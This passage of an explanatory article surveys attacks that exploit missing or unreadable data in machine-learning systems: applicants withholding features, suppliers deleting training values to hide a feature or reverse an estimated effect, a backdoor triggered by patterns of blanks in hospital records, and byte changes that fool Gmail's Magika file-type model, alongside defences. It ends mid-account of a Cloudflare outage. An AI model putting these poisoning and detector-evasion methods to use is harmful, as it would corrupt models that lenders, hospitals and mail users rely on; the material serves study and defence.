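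Filling gaps with averages sometimes worked well. With only four features, the ordinary model scored .791 on Australia and .660 on Poland despite withholding, within .001 of hill-climbing. The filled-in values happened to count against applicants in these cases so, by the linear rule from the previous section, few had a reason to hide anything. An operator can't rely on this, because each added feature may have an average that helps applicants who withhold their own value. On Australia, withholding lowered the same approach's score by half a point with four features and by ten points with all of them.

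Another common approach, reduced-feature modelling, trains a separate model for each combination of available features. With four features, its accuracy on the Australia dataset fell from .808 to .545 when applicants withheld data. Applicants could choose their model by choosing which features to reveal, and some of the models were trained on few examples and were lenient. Hill-climbing also gives applicants several classifiers to choose from, but it trains them on the assumption that each applicant will use the most lenient one.

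Accuracy can hide this failure when one outcome is much more common than the other. On a highly unbalanced dataset, the ordinary models tended to accept everyone once applicants withheld data, but were still highly accurate because most applicants belonged to the accepted class. A fraud model that approved every payment would also have high accuracy, because most payments are legitimate.

Every simulated applicant in these experiments knew the model and chose perfectly what to withhold, so real applicants would probably do less damage. But the researchers created the innocent gaps at random, whereas real gaps are often more common in particular groups. They also assumed that the training data came from people who had not yet started withholding data. They left open how to train a truthful classifier on records that applicants have already edited to suit an earlier model.

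### An opponent who deletes the best evidence

A loan applicant hides only what counts against them. *Nightmare at Test Time* (Globerson and Roweis, 2006) considers a more hostile opponent, who deletes up to K features from every case to do the most damage. This opponent also removes evidence that would help deserving applicants, as a saboteur who disrupts a data source might.

Their method, FDROP, trains a linear classifier with weights w to minimise:

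½‖w‖² + C × Σᵢ max over αᵢ of [1 − yᵢ w · (xᵢ ∘ (1 − αᵢ))]₊

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1, the correct class of case i, and αᵢ is a list of zeros and ones whose K ones mark the deleted features. The symbol ∘ multiplies two lists item by item, so deleted features become 0. The brackets [ ]₊ turn negative numbers into 0, so a case adds no loss if it is on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1. The first term keeps the weights small, and C sets the balance between the two terms.

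For given weights, the opponent does the most damage by deleting the K features that contribute most to the correct answer, which are those with the largest yᵢ wⱼ xᵢⱼ. Suppose three features contribute 2, 0.5 and 0.3, for a total of 2.8. With K = 1, the opponent deletes the first, which leaves 0.8 and a loss of 0.2. If the contributions were 1, 0.9 and 0.9, the total would be the same, but deleting the largest would leave 1.8 and no loss. FDROP therefore tends to spread the weight over several features.

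FDROP protects against a different threat from the one Krishnaswamy and colleagues studied. It allows negative weights, so an applicant can still gain by hiding a damaging value, and it is designed for only K deletions, whereas a withholding applicant may hide everything. A truthful classifier, in turn, offers little protection against someone who deletes other people's good evidence, because it treats those people as if they never had it.

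Globerson and Roweis tested FDROP on pairs of easily confused handwritten digits, such as 4 and 9, with 50 training images of each digit. When they deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels from the test images, FDROP's error rate rose less than that of a standard linear classifier. However, they chose the pixels at random. To distinguish 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing, FDROP worked best when trained to withstand only about 25 deletions, because random deletions do less harm than deliberately chosen ones.

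Later researchers trained for the average case instead. Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, minimised the expected loss over random deletions:

(1/N) × Σᵢ E[loss(x̃ᵢ, yᵢ)]

Here x̃ᵢ is a randomly damaged copy of case i. For common loss functions, they calculated or approximated this average without generating any damaged copies. On handwritten digits with randomly deleted pixels, their logistic model made fewer errors than FDROP at every level of deletion. With half the pixels missing, average-case training reduced the logistic model's own error by 60%.

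The two models used different loss functions, which could explain part of the difference. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2015) made a fairer comparison in *Dropout Training for SVMs with Data Augmentation* by applying average-case training to the same type of loss that FDROP uses. Their model also did better than FDROP when more than 10% of the pixels were missing.

Neither result shows that average-case training is better against an opponent who chooses what to delete. Suppose a model has 20 features and depends heavily on one of them. Deleting two features at random removes the important one 10% of the time, but an opponent who knows which one matters can remove it every time. Average-case training gives that failure a weight of only 10%, so the trained model may still depend heavily on the feature if that improves results in the other cases. Both studies also tuned their models on examples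 with the same rate of random deletion as the test data, which an operator facing an attacker would not have. Van der Maaten and colleagues said they were studying random deletion and argued that the adversarial case is much rarer in practice. That may be true of broken sensors, but it is a weak argument for a fraud model, whose purpose is to deal with adversaries.

### Does it help to keep the model secret?

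The credit experiments assumed that applicants know the classifier. Operators of fraud systems usually keep their classifiers secret, but a thief can choose what to hide from a linear model without knowing its weights.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, found that hiding the classifier can even increase the number of mistakes. In their model, applicants arrive one at a time and can change their features within limits, and the decision-maker can update its classifier after each case. Applicants can't see the current classifier but know all the earlier ones, as when universities publish past admission cutoffs. They respond to a weighted average of the earlier classifiers, in which the most recent has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, so older classifiers count for more when γ is close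 to 1.

The researchers compared worst-case numbers of mistakes. Ignoring logarithmic terms, their guarantee with a hidden classifier is worse than the known guarantee with a public one by a factor of up to:

k_in / (1 − γ)

Here k_in is the largest number of different true records that can look the same. Each part of this factor is provably unavoidable in some situations. With γ = 0.9, the memory part alone is 10.

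The memory part appears because applicants keep responding to old rules. When the decision-maker corrects a bad classifier, people still present whatever used to work, and the new classifier misjudges them until they forget the old one. The k_in part appears because secrecy makes mistakes less informative. Applicants who can see that nothing they do will get them accepted have no reason to change anything, so a rejected application shows their true features. If they are guessing, they may change their features in vain, and the decision-maker can't tell what the originals were.

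Withholding can make k_in very large. With three features that each have ten possible values, 11³ = 1,331 records could produce a blank form, counting those that already had gaps. The guarantee covers the worst case and isn't a forecast. The proof also assumes that some available classifier would make no mistakes if everyone responded to it, and that the decision-maker doesn't randomise. Payments companies also don't publish their old models, so fraudsters have to learn from approvals and refusals.

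*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) argues that full disclosure is not always the best policy. In its model, training jointly optimises the classifier and how much the system reveals about it. This result is compatible with Shao and colleagues' because deliberately designed uncertainty is different from hiding each new model while people remember the old ones.

The uncertainty may also fade over time. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) simulates applicants who begin with several candidate classifiers and revise their beliefs by observing decisions and occasionally probing the system. A fraudster with many stolen cards can do the same. Secrecy may therefore work for a while, but an operator that depends on it has to estimate how long. A truthful classifier doesn't have this problem, since even people who know exactly how it works have no reason to withhold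 data.

### People who lack data, and people who prefer not to share it

Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that their truthful classifiers may hurt groups with more missing data, and compare these groups to immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history. They consider this harm inevitable to some extent, because if an applicant could be accepted without providing any features, everyone could be accepted by withholding all their features.

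*I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) starts from the opposite concern, that people who decline to share optional data should not suffer for it. In its example, a health insurer asks everyone for basic information such as age and state of residence, and offers an optional fitness app. People who use such apps tend to be fitter, so an ordinary model could predict that someone without the app is less fit, leading the insurer to charge them more. Many countries prohibit insurers from raising the basic premium of customers who don't share data.

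Their standard, Protected User Consent, sets the prediction as follows, where b is the basic information and z is the optional value:

- if the person shares z, the prediction is the expected outcome for people who have the same b and shared the same z
- if the person does not share z, the prediction is the expected outcome for everyone with the same b, whether they shared z or not

The second rule prevents the model from learning anything from the refusal itself. Leemann and colleagues proved that the resulting model has the lowest expected error possible under this restriction, and that it is never less accurate overall than a model that ignores z for everyone.

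To train such a model, they copy each record that contains the optional value, blank out that value in the copy, and add the copy to the training data. In their example, three customers have the same basic information. Two share their fitness scores and cost the insurer $3,000 and $5,000, while the third shares nothing and costs $64,000. An ordinary model would learn to predict $64,000 for a blank. Adding blanked copies of the first two customers' records brings the average cost for a blank to $24,000, the same as for the whole group.

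Without this protection, people can be penalised heavily for not sharing data. In one experiment, when people did not give their working hours, a random forest predicted incomes 18.8% lower than a model that never used working hours. With the added copies, its predictions were 1.2% higher than that model's. The researchers created most of the gaps artificially, making a value's chance of being missing depend on the value itself. The experiment therefore shows how a model can penalise people for withholding data, but not how large the penalty is for real customers.

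They also considered customers who share a value only if it lowers their premium. If the law fixes the premium for non-sharers at the prediction from basic information, their model still has the lowest possible error. The insurer can automate the customer's choice by ignoring the optional value whenever it would raise the premium. This also satisfies Krishnaswamy and colleagues' definition of truthfulness, because revealing more never raises a customer's premium. Both aims can therefore be met, as long as the basic information is compulsory.

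The drawback is that the model can no longer use unfavorable information that people prefer to hide. Suppose fitness scores predicted the three customers' costs perfectly. The first two would share theirs and pay $3,000 and $5,000, and the third would stay silent and pay $24,000. The insurer would collect $32,000 to cover costs of $72,000. It could make up the difference by charging everyone more, but if it charged only the silent customer more, it would break the rule that protects non-sharers. Leemann and colleagues' optimality result concerns prediction error and does not guarantee that premiums cover costs.

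The college faces the same trade-off. It could protect honest ACT-only applicants by accepting everyone who sends a single high ACT score, but it would then make 120 mistakes instead of 80. If a merchant followed Protected User Consent, a fraudster who used a new device and hid five failed payments would get the same score as an average buyer on a new device. Treating withheld data this way may be acceptable for an insurer's optional fitness data, but it would defeat the purpose of a fraud check.

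Operators can treat each feature differently and give people who lack one kind of data another way to qualify. Hill-climbing allows this because a classifier that uses only other features can still accept an applicant without an SAT score. Outside evidence can resolve the conflict more directly. If the testing organisation confirms that an applicant never took the SAT, the college no longer has to treat that applicant like someone who hid a low score.

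## Missing values planted in training data

A supplier who hides values in a training set can change the model and, with it, every later decision, whereas an applicant who hides a low test score affects only one. Suppose a merchant trains its fraud model on past payments from an outside processor, and the processor blanks out a few hundred well-chosen values without altering any others. The remaining values are all true, any cryptographic signatures on them stay valid, and a search for outliers finds nothing unusual. The merchant can see the blanks but may not suspect tampering, because it is used to missing values.

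*Deception by Omission* (Koyuncu, Yener and colleagues, 2023) introduced this attack, called adversarial missingness, against causal discovery algorithms, which try to infer from data which variables influence which others. In the paper's scenario, the supplier passes on signed sensor readings, and an auditor may compare the finished model with independent data, so the false model has to stay close to the true one.

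Their first method hides values so that the visible ones look like a sample from a false distribution. It keeps each value with probability:

(false share / true share) / (largest such ratio)

Suppose 80% of frauds come from new devices and 20% from familiar ones, and the attacker wants the recorded values to show an even split. The ratios of target share to actual share are 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for new devices and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for familiar ones. The attacker therefore keeps the device value for every fraud from a familiar device, but for only 0.625 / 2.5 = 25% of those from new devices. Out of 100 frauds, 20 of each kind keep their device value. The other 60 have it blanked, and few modellers would accept a dataset with so many gaps.

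The researchers therefore also trained a neural network to choose the deletions, with a penalty for each one. They tried it on 853 measurements of 11 signalling molecules in cells and aimed to hide a link between two molecules. The network deleted 14% of all values, and the link disappeared in 70 to 100% of trials, depending on the discovery algorithm. Deleting the same amount at random hid the link in 15 to 65% of trials, except with one algorithm that always missed it.

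### Choosing what to delete

Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Missing Data Remediation Strategies Using Adversarial Missingness Attacks*, extended the attack to ordinary prediction models. An attacker can't try every option, because 1,000 records with 10 features allow 2^10,000 patterns of deletion. The researchers searched for a deletion rule instead, which gives each record a probability of losing certain values. The rule can take the whole record into account, including the outcome. The search has two levels:

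minimise over φ: g(θ(φ)) + λ × Ω(φ), where θ(φ) is the θ that minimises f(θ, φ)

In the lower level, on the right, the modeller trains a model with parameters θ by minimising the error f on the data that the deletion rule φ leaves behind. In the upper level, which describes the attacker, g measures how far the trained model is from the one the attacker wants, Ω is the expected share of deleted values, and λ sets the penalty for deleting more.

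The attacker's program works out which model the victim would train under the current rule, calculates how a small change to the rule would shift that model, adjusts the rule and repeats. This requires a training error that changes smoothly with φ, but each value in the data is either present or absent. The researchers solved this by averaging over the possible deletions, and the form of the average depends on how the modeller treats gaps.

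If the modeller drops incomplete rows, each row counts in proportion to its chance of staying complete. A payment that stays complete 10% of the time has a tenth of the influence of one that always stays complete. The supplier can therefore reweight the training data by deleting values, without adding or changing any.

If the modeller uses mean imputation, each deletion removes a true value and also shifts the average that fills all the gaps. The filled value is approximately:

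Σ pᵢxᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Here xᵢ is the true value in row i and pᵢ is its chance of staying visible. Take ten payments and their numbers of recent failed payments:

| | Six honest payments | Four fraudulent payments | Average of visible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| True data | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 4, 6 | 1.8 |
| After two deletions | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, blank, blank | 1 |
| After mean imputation | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

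In the true data, the fraudulent payments average three failures and the honest ones average one. After the deletions, both groups average one, so a linear model gives the feature a weight of zero. This result depends on the deletions lowering the mean that the software uses to fill the gaps. If the software had used the original mean of 1.8, the fraudulent payments would have averaged 1.4 and the feature would have kept some of its predictive value.

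Dropping the two incomplete rows wouldn't help the merchant, because the two remaining frauds also average one failure. A missingness indicator would help, since both blanks are in fraud rows. A supplier who expected an indicator would also have to hide some counts in the non-fraud rows, so that blanks no longer predicted fraud.

### Making a useful feature look irrelevant

Koyuncu and colleagues illustrate the attack with a two-feature classification problem. They hid one feature in 8.4% of the samples, and the modeller used mean imputation. That feature then had almost no effect on the model's predictions, and its coefficient had a p-value of 0.688, far above the conventional 0.05 cutoff for significance. A high p-value doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant, but many analysts would drop the feature. *Exploiting the Data Gap*, the 2024 version of the study, reports that accuracy fell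 only from 83.6% to 83.1%, so checking accuracy would not have alerted them.

The researchers then attacked one highly significant feature in each of four real datasets, such as income in the California housing data and the instalment rate in German credit records. They hid between 4.5% and 18.1% of the feature's values, except in one attack on the housing data, which needed 40.2%. When the attacker knew how the modeller handled missing values, the feature always lost its significance. Deleting the same share of values at random never had this effect.

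The 2024 version also tests attackers who guess the wrong treatment. The table shows how many times the feature lost its significance across three datasets (housing, wine quality and German credit).

| Modeller's treatment | Attack designed for mean imputation | Attack designed for dropping rows | Attack designed for regression imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dropping incomplete rows | 1 | 3 | 3 |
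| Regression imputation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| MICE | 1 | 1 | 1 |

MICE (multiple imputation by chained equations) repeatedly predicts each incomplete column from the others and adds random variation. It failed to protect the feature's significance only on the German credit data, where the evidence for the feature was already weakest, and on the fourth dataset, which covers diabetes. It protected the feature's coefficient less well. On the housing data, the attack designed to exploit dropping incomplete rows still moved MICE's coefficients about four times closer to the attacker's target than random gaps did. The researchers used single MICE imputations and noted that pooling several could weaken the attack.

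The loss of accuracy depended on how much the model relied on the feature. On the wine data, accuracy was about 72% with either targeted or random deletions. On the housing data, hiding incomes raised the normalised squared error from 0.42 to 0.59. A modeller with a clean test set would probably notice that increase, so the attack is easiest to hide when other features can replace the lost one.

Koyuncu and colleagues found no defence designed for this attack, so they tried two from research on false training data. Both score each training row by how much it helps on a clean validation set, and discard the lowest-scoring rows. LAVA failed on the wine data even after discarding half the rows. KNN-Shapley restored the significance of income in the housing data after discarding 30%, but the coefficients remained six to seven times closer to the attacker's target than to the true ones. Such methods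 are designed to discard harmful rows, but the harm here comes from values removed from the data.

### Reversing an estimated effect

Organisations also use models to estimate what an action achieves, such as whether an extra identity check reduces fraud. The researchers attacked this kind of estimate using data on 11,400 pairs of twins who weighed less than 2 kg at birth. The "treatment" was being the heavier twin. Mortality was 16.08% among the heavier twins and 17.69% among the lighter ones, so the true effect was −1.61 percentage points. The attacker wanted the modeller to estimate an effect of +10 points, which would mean that being heavier made death much more likely.

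The attacker could hide only two features, the length of pregnancy and the mother's weight gain, and designed the deletions for a simple logistic model. The researchers used mean imputation to fill in the missing values, then applied four estimators to the data. TARNet and T-Net are neural networks, and a causal forest is a collection of decision trees. The columns show the share of rows the attacker controlled.

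| Estimator | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 9.9 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| TARNet | 10.5 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| T-Net | 10.4 | 7.4 | 3.7 | −1.5 |
| Causal forest | 7.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The estimate had the wrong sign in 15 of the 16 cases. The neural networks' results are less reliable, because even random deletions moved their estimates to anywhere between −4.7 and 0, while the estimates from the linear model and the causal forest stayed near the true value. The attack also inflated the estimate when the modeller used MICE or a version of the causal forest that learns from missing values directly.

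Limited access makes the attack easier to notice as well as weaker. With full access, the attacker hid 7.2% of the values in the two columns. With access to only a quarter of the rows, the attacker hid 12.5% across the whole dataset, so half of the values in those rows were blank. A modeller who compared suppliers would see that one had far more missing values than the rest.

### A trigger made of blanks

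Attackers can also use missing values to trigger a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen output whenever a particular pattern appears. The attacker plants the rule by adding examples of the pattern, labeled with the chosen output, to the training data. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses the pattern of missing values as the trigger.

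The experiments used MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from a US hospital. The models used 17 measurements from the first 48 hours of a stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. Preprocessing arranges each stay into a grid of 48 hours by 17 measurements. Typically, 57% of the 816 cells are empty. The software fills an empty cell with the last measured value or, if there is none, with a default. It also gives the model a mask, a second grid with a missingness indicator for each cell.

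To poison a record, the attacker replaces its mask with the trigger mask and changes the data to match. The attacker erases any measurement that the trigger marks as missing and, if the trigger marks an unmeasured cell as measured, enters the value that the software would have filled in. The attacker then flips the label from survival to death, or the reverse. Unlike adversarial missingness, this attack involves false entries, so signatures on measurements and outcomes would block it.

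Random masks don't look like those of real patients, whose measurements follow hospital routines. The researchers therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate new examples like those it has seen, to produce realistic masks. In a numerical comparison, these masks resembled real ones much more than random masks did, but the researchers didn't test whether human inspectors could spot them.

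The attack worked on a linear model, a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) and two recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU, which process the record hour by hour. Poisoning 2% of the training records was enough for all four. Performance is measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model flags most of the deaths and few survivors. With the trigger present, this area fell by up to 0.45, to below the 0.115 expected from random guessing. On records without the trigger, it fell by only about 0.01 on average, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal the backdoor.

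Poisoning 0.4% of the records made the trigger work 98% of the time on the linear model. *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks* (2021) described an earlier attack that slightly changed the measured values and left the missing ones alone, so that unusual gaps would not reveal it. That attack had to poison 3% of the records to reach the same success rate. According to Joe and colleagues, the later attack needed fewer records because a fixed pattern of gaps is easier for a model to learn than changes that vary from patient to patient.

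The fixed pattern may also make the attack detectable by counting duplicate masks. If the attacker reuses one mask, the same arrangement of 816 cells appears in 2% of the training records, and genuine patients' records should rarely match so exactly. An attacker could respond by varying the trigger.

### Who could carry out these attacks

A supplier who already holds the true records needs little equipment to carry out an adversarial missingness attack. The longest training run in the 2024 experiments took less than 30 minutes on a desktop processor. A loan broker who supplies repayment histories, for example, might want a lender to conclude that the instalment rate doesn't matter. The broker would need to know roughly what kind of model the lender trains and how it handles missing values, although the attack still works with some wrong guesses.

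The mask backdoor is harder to carry out because the attacker must poison the training data and later impose the trigger on a live record. A patient can't control which of 816 measurements a hospital takes, and a staff member who can edit the record could often do harm more directly. A checkout form would suit the attack better, since buyers choose which optional fields to leave blank, but Joe and colleagues did not test triggers as short as those fields would allow.

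Such an attack is also plausible in insurance. *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT* (2024) points out that an applicant who gives a false age as a trigger would invalidate the contract. Using a blank optional answer as the trigger would avoid a false statement. The paper also suggests that altering one branch's data could be enough to plant a backdoor, but that the attack could fail if preprocessing removes the feature that carries the trigger.

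Hospitals that pool data face a similar risk from insiders. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* lists laboratory staff, data analysts and research coordinators among those who could insert poisoned records. It argues that 250 records from one of 50 institutions could plant a backdoor while making up 0.025% of the data. The 0.4% in the results on missing patterns is 16 times as much, so those results don't support such a low figure.

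There are no results for either attack on boosted trees, such as XGBoost, or on tabular foundation models. The search for deletions requires a model whose training error changes smoothly, which rules out trees, so an attacker would have to design the deletions for another model and hope that they transfer. The causal forest results suggest that they can, but with less effect. Koyuncu and colleagues also did not test pooled multiple imputation, nearest-neighbour imputation or generative models. Joe and colleagues expect the mask backdoor to be less successful against models that receive no mask, although decision trees that accept missing values can learn patterns in them without one.

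### Defences against planted gaps

Removing the mask can worsen a model's predictions, because gaps in medical records contain a lot of information about patients. *Conditional Generation of Medical Time Series for Extrapolation to Underrepresented Populations* (2022) reports that a model predicting ventilation use on MIMIC-III had an AUROC of 0.811 with measurements and masks, and 0.796 with masks alone.

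General backdoor defences have done badly on tabular data. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) used triggers made of altered values to backdoor XGBoost and three neural networks, with success rates of up to 100%. Spectral Signatures, which looks for training rows with unusual internal representations, missed the attack in over 78% of cases. Fine-Pruning, which removes parts of a network that are inactive on clean data, failed in over 75%. Two other detectors, Neural Cleanse and Beatrix, never caught it. Nobody appears to have tested these defences on triggers made of missing values, but these results give little reason to expect them to work.

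Against adversarial missingness, the most relevant progress is theoretical. Ma, Verchand and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation beyond Missing (Completely) at Random*, study data in which most gaps are random but a share ε of the records is subject to any rule at all, including a malicious one:

observed data = (1 − ε) × data with random gaps + ε × data with gaps chosen by any rule

Because the attacker can hide values but not change them, the modeller can sometimes recover the feature's true distribution. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, there are no random gaps, and the attacker controls 20% of the records. At least 80% of the records at each value then remain visible. A bell curve centred on 0.5 has about four times as many values near 3 as one centred on 0, so the attacker can't make it look like the curve centred on 0 by hiding a fifth of those values.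 With more data, the modeller can look further into the tails and rule out smaller shifts.

The drawback is that few records lie in the tails. Verchand, Pensia and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional estimation with missing data*, found that estimating the averages of d features to within an error of ρ takes roughly d × e^(1/ρ²) records, and that the broad families of fast algorithms they examined need roughly d^(1/ρ²). For 20 features and an error of half a standard deviation, these formulas give about 1,100 and 160,000 records respectively, ignoring constants. For linear regression, which is easier, a simple, fast method comes close to the best possible accuracy, even if the gaps depend on the outcome.

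This is the closest to a defence for a modeller who drops incomplete rows, but it assumes normally distributed features, and counts of failed payments are far from normal. Ma and colleagues show that if the modeller knows only that a feature has finite variance, some of the error remains no matter how much data they collect.

The modeller may not know ε either. Not knowing it adds little to the error of Ma and colleagues' estimates, but it can make valid error margins very wide. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) describes a related result for corrupted values, in which margins that are valid for any unknown amount of corruption shrink like 1 / √(log n), where n is the number of records, instead of the usual 1 / √n. With 10,000 records, they would be about 33 times as wide as usual, again ignoring constants.

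An attacker who sees the whole dataset before choosing what to hide is more dangerous. Chérief-Abdellatif and Näf (2025), in *Parametric MMD Estimation with Missing Values*, note that such an attacker can ruin a tail-based estimate, the average of the smallest and largest visible values, by hiding the smallest values and leaving the largest. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates*, worked out the limits for linear regression when the attacker may delete up to a share η of each column. The error no longer disappears with more data. Up to a constant factor, it is as large as if the attacker had replaced the values with invented ones without revealing which ones.

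One reason is that the attacker can choose different rows in each column. With 100 features, deleting 1% of each column can leave a gap in every row. Once η exceeds 7 / √d, no method can guarantee a meaningfully better estimate than setting every coefficient to zero. That threshold is 70% for 100 features and 7% for 10,000.

These results are a reason to limit how many rows any one supplier controls, so that an attacker cannot alter most of the data. A modeller can also ask the original source for the true values for a random sample of the blanks. In the example with ten payments, the source would give 4 or 6 where the merchant's software had filled in 1.

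## Inputs the software cannot read, and decisions made without a score

Hiding one value leaves the model with all the others, but getting the software to misread or skip a whole input can remove every informative feature at once. The model may then score the wrong thing, or the operator may have to decide without a score. A more accurate model doesn't help, because the failure happens before the model runs.

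### When two programs read the same file differently

A malware scanner on a mail server must infer an attachment's file type before it can search for anything harmful. It then parses the file accordingly, for example by unpacking an archive or finding the macros in a document. The recipient's computer later does the same with different software. If the two programs interpret the file differently, the scanner may search the wrong bytes and find nothing, while the recipient's computer opens the file correctly and runs the malware.

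In 2012, Jana and Shmatikov's *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* showed how general this problem is. It described chameleon attacks, which exploit disagreements about a file's type, and werewolf attacks, which exploit disagreements about its internal structure. Both change only the information that describes the file, not the malicious code. Jana and Shmatikov modified five very simple viruses and counted an attack as successful if a scanner detected the original file but missed the modified one, and at least one ordinary program could still use the modified file. They found 45 such attacks, and each of the 36 scanners they tested missed some of them. Three attacks also got past Gmail's scanner, which they tested without knowing what it was.

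The obvious remedy is to write a better parser, the part of a scanner that takes files apart. But many files in circulation break the rules of their own format, and each program copes with them in its own way. In one test, the researchers opened the same damaged archive with three Linux programs. The first could not extract it. The second extracted it with a warning. The third is a graphical front end for the second, and it treated the warning as a failure. If program i turns a malformed file x into Sᵢ(x), a scanner that protects users of n programs has to examine:

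S₁(x) ∪ S₂(x) ∪ … ∪ Sₙ(x)

The scanner's makers would have to reproduce every program's bugs, including those nobody has found yet, and update the scanner whenever a user installs a new version. Rejecting all malformed files isn't practical either. Jana and Shmatikov cite an estimate that up to 68% of Windows executables in circulation deviate from the specification.

Using several scanners offers limited protection, because one of the 45 attacks fooled 35 of the 36 scanners and an attacker can combine several attacks in one file. A scanner can also open each file in a virtual copy of the recipient's computer, but the copy has to match exactly, including how the user answers a prompt to repair a corrupted file. The most promising remedy is to parse the file only once. The application does this in a part of the program with few privileges, passes the result to the scanner, and continues only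 if the scanner finds nothing. Sharing code between the scanner and the application has a similar effect. The open-source scanner ClamAV resisted two of the attacks on compressed files because its decompression library had the same origins as the program that opens them.

### Sending a file to the wrong detector

The 2012 attacks exploited hand-written rules for recognising file types. Google has since added a machine learning model for this job, and *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on that model.

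Gmail handles too many attachments to run its most compute-intensive detectors on all of them. It first runs a fast check for known malware, then uses classifiers to identify each file's type and route it to a specialised scanner, such as a PDF or JavaScript scanner. One of these classifiers is Magika, Google's open-source neural network. Google reported that Magika let it send 11% more files to specialised scanners. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, split equally between the beginning, middle and end. An attacker who can make Magika mistake a PDF for another file type doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, because the file isn't sent to it.

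When the study began, Gmail used the same model parameters as the public version of Magika. The researchers could therefore calculate on their own computers which bytes affected Magika's answer most, change one, and repeat. When they ignored whether the files would still work, changing five bytes was enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of the files in a test set that covered 113 types. They then tried seven common formats, changing only bytes that can change without breaking the file. They succeeded for 90% of these files with 13 changed bytes, and for all of them with no limit on the number of changes.

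These percentages measure mistakes by Magika, which is only one part of Gmail's defences. To test the whole pipeline, the researchers sent one malicious PDF to an account of their own. They had to remove the .pdf extension, because Gmail otherwise seemed to send the file to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's classification. They also chose a sample that popular antivirus products missed, and altered it to get past older tools for recognising file types. Gmail delivered it, and it opened normally on Ubuntu Linux. One delivery shows that the attack could work, but not how often, and many recipients would hesitate to open an attachment without an extension.

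Nasr and colleagues then looked for a defence that Google could use while keeping Magika public. They assumed an attacker who knows the method and has similar training data, but not the production model itself. Retraining the model privately from a different random starting point reduced the success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes to 35%, compared with about 90% against a known model. But an attacker can reverse most of that reduction by training several substitute models and finding changes that fool all of them. Secretly changing which bytes the model reads failed in the same way. They also tried adversarial training, which adds attacked files with their correct labels to the training data. This protected the model only against attacks that changed no more bytes than those used in training. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when training used ten-byte changes,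 and to below 90% when it used fifteen-byte changes.

Google's deployed defence scrambles the input with a secret key. The software divides the 1,536 bytes into 96 blocks of 16 and puts each block through one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. Google trains the production model on bytes scrambled with the same key. An attacker can copy the method but has to guess the key, so the substitute models learn from differently scrambled bytes, and changes that fool them rarely fool the production model. An attacker who trained 512 substitute models succeeded only 20% of the time, even with 50 changed bytes. Adding more rounds significantly reduced accuracy because it hid the patterns that distinguish file types. One round adds less than a microsecond per file.

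The improvement from 13 bytes to 50 is hard to interpret, because the first figure is for an attacker who has the exact model and the second is for one who doesn't have the key. Fifty bytes is also a small obstacle, since most common binary formats leave room for more than 1,000 freely chosen bytes near the start of the file, according to the same study. Large numbers of random changes sometimes fool the defended model, and an attacker who can send Gmail many test files could do better than one who works only from substitute models. The results do support the study's narrower claim that having the public version of Magika no longer gives an attacker an advantage.

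### Inputs too large to inspect

Scanning takes time and memory, so many tools skip files above a certain size or read only the first part. Some attackers exploit this by adding junk data to malware. *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020), from MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of techniques attackers have used, records that the espionage group APT29 used large files to get past security products with fixed size limits, and that the makers of the malware families Emotet and QakBot also inflated their files. Added images brought the banking malware Grandoreiro to at least 300 MB. Padding can also serve other purposes, such as changing a file's fingerprint so that it no longer matches a blocklist.

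The catalogue lists no easy way to prevent this, since large files are normal. It suggests looking for large files with little legitimate content, then watching what they do when run.

Operators of web firewalls face the same choice with the data that visitors send to a website. For some types of service, AWS's firewall receives only the first 8,192 bytes of a request, and the operator chooses how each rule handles anything longer. AWS gives the example of a 9,000-byte request and a rule that looks for a common kind of malicious script. With "continue", the firewall inspects the first 8,192 bytes and ignores the last 808. With "match", it treats the request as if it contained the script, and with "not match", as if it didn't, whatever the request actually contains. A match triggers the action the rule specifies, so "match" stops the request if the rule blocks and lets it in if the rule allows.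 According to AWS's *Body*, operators can pay to raise the limit for several other types of service, where it starts at 16 KB, but they must still choose how to handle requests that exceed it.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025

At Cloudflare, whose network passes traffic between websites and their visitors, the description of a model's features became unreadable, and the software had to handle millions of requests without a valid score. These requests were ordinary, unlike the inputs that caused the problems in the earlier cases.

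Cloudflare's Bot Management uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a program. The model needs a file that lists its features, and Cloudflare generates a new one every five minutes to react to new bots. According to the post-mortem that Cloudflare (2025) published the same day, engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC, which made a second set of tables visible. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying the database. It now returned the second set of columns as well as the first, so the file contained many duplicate features.

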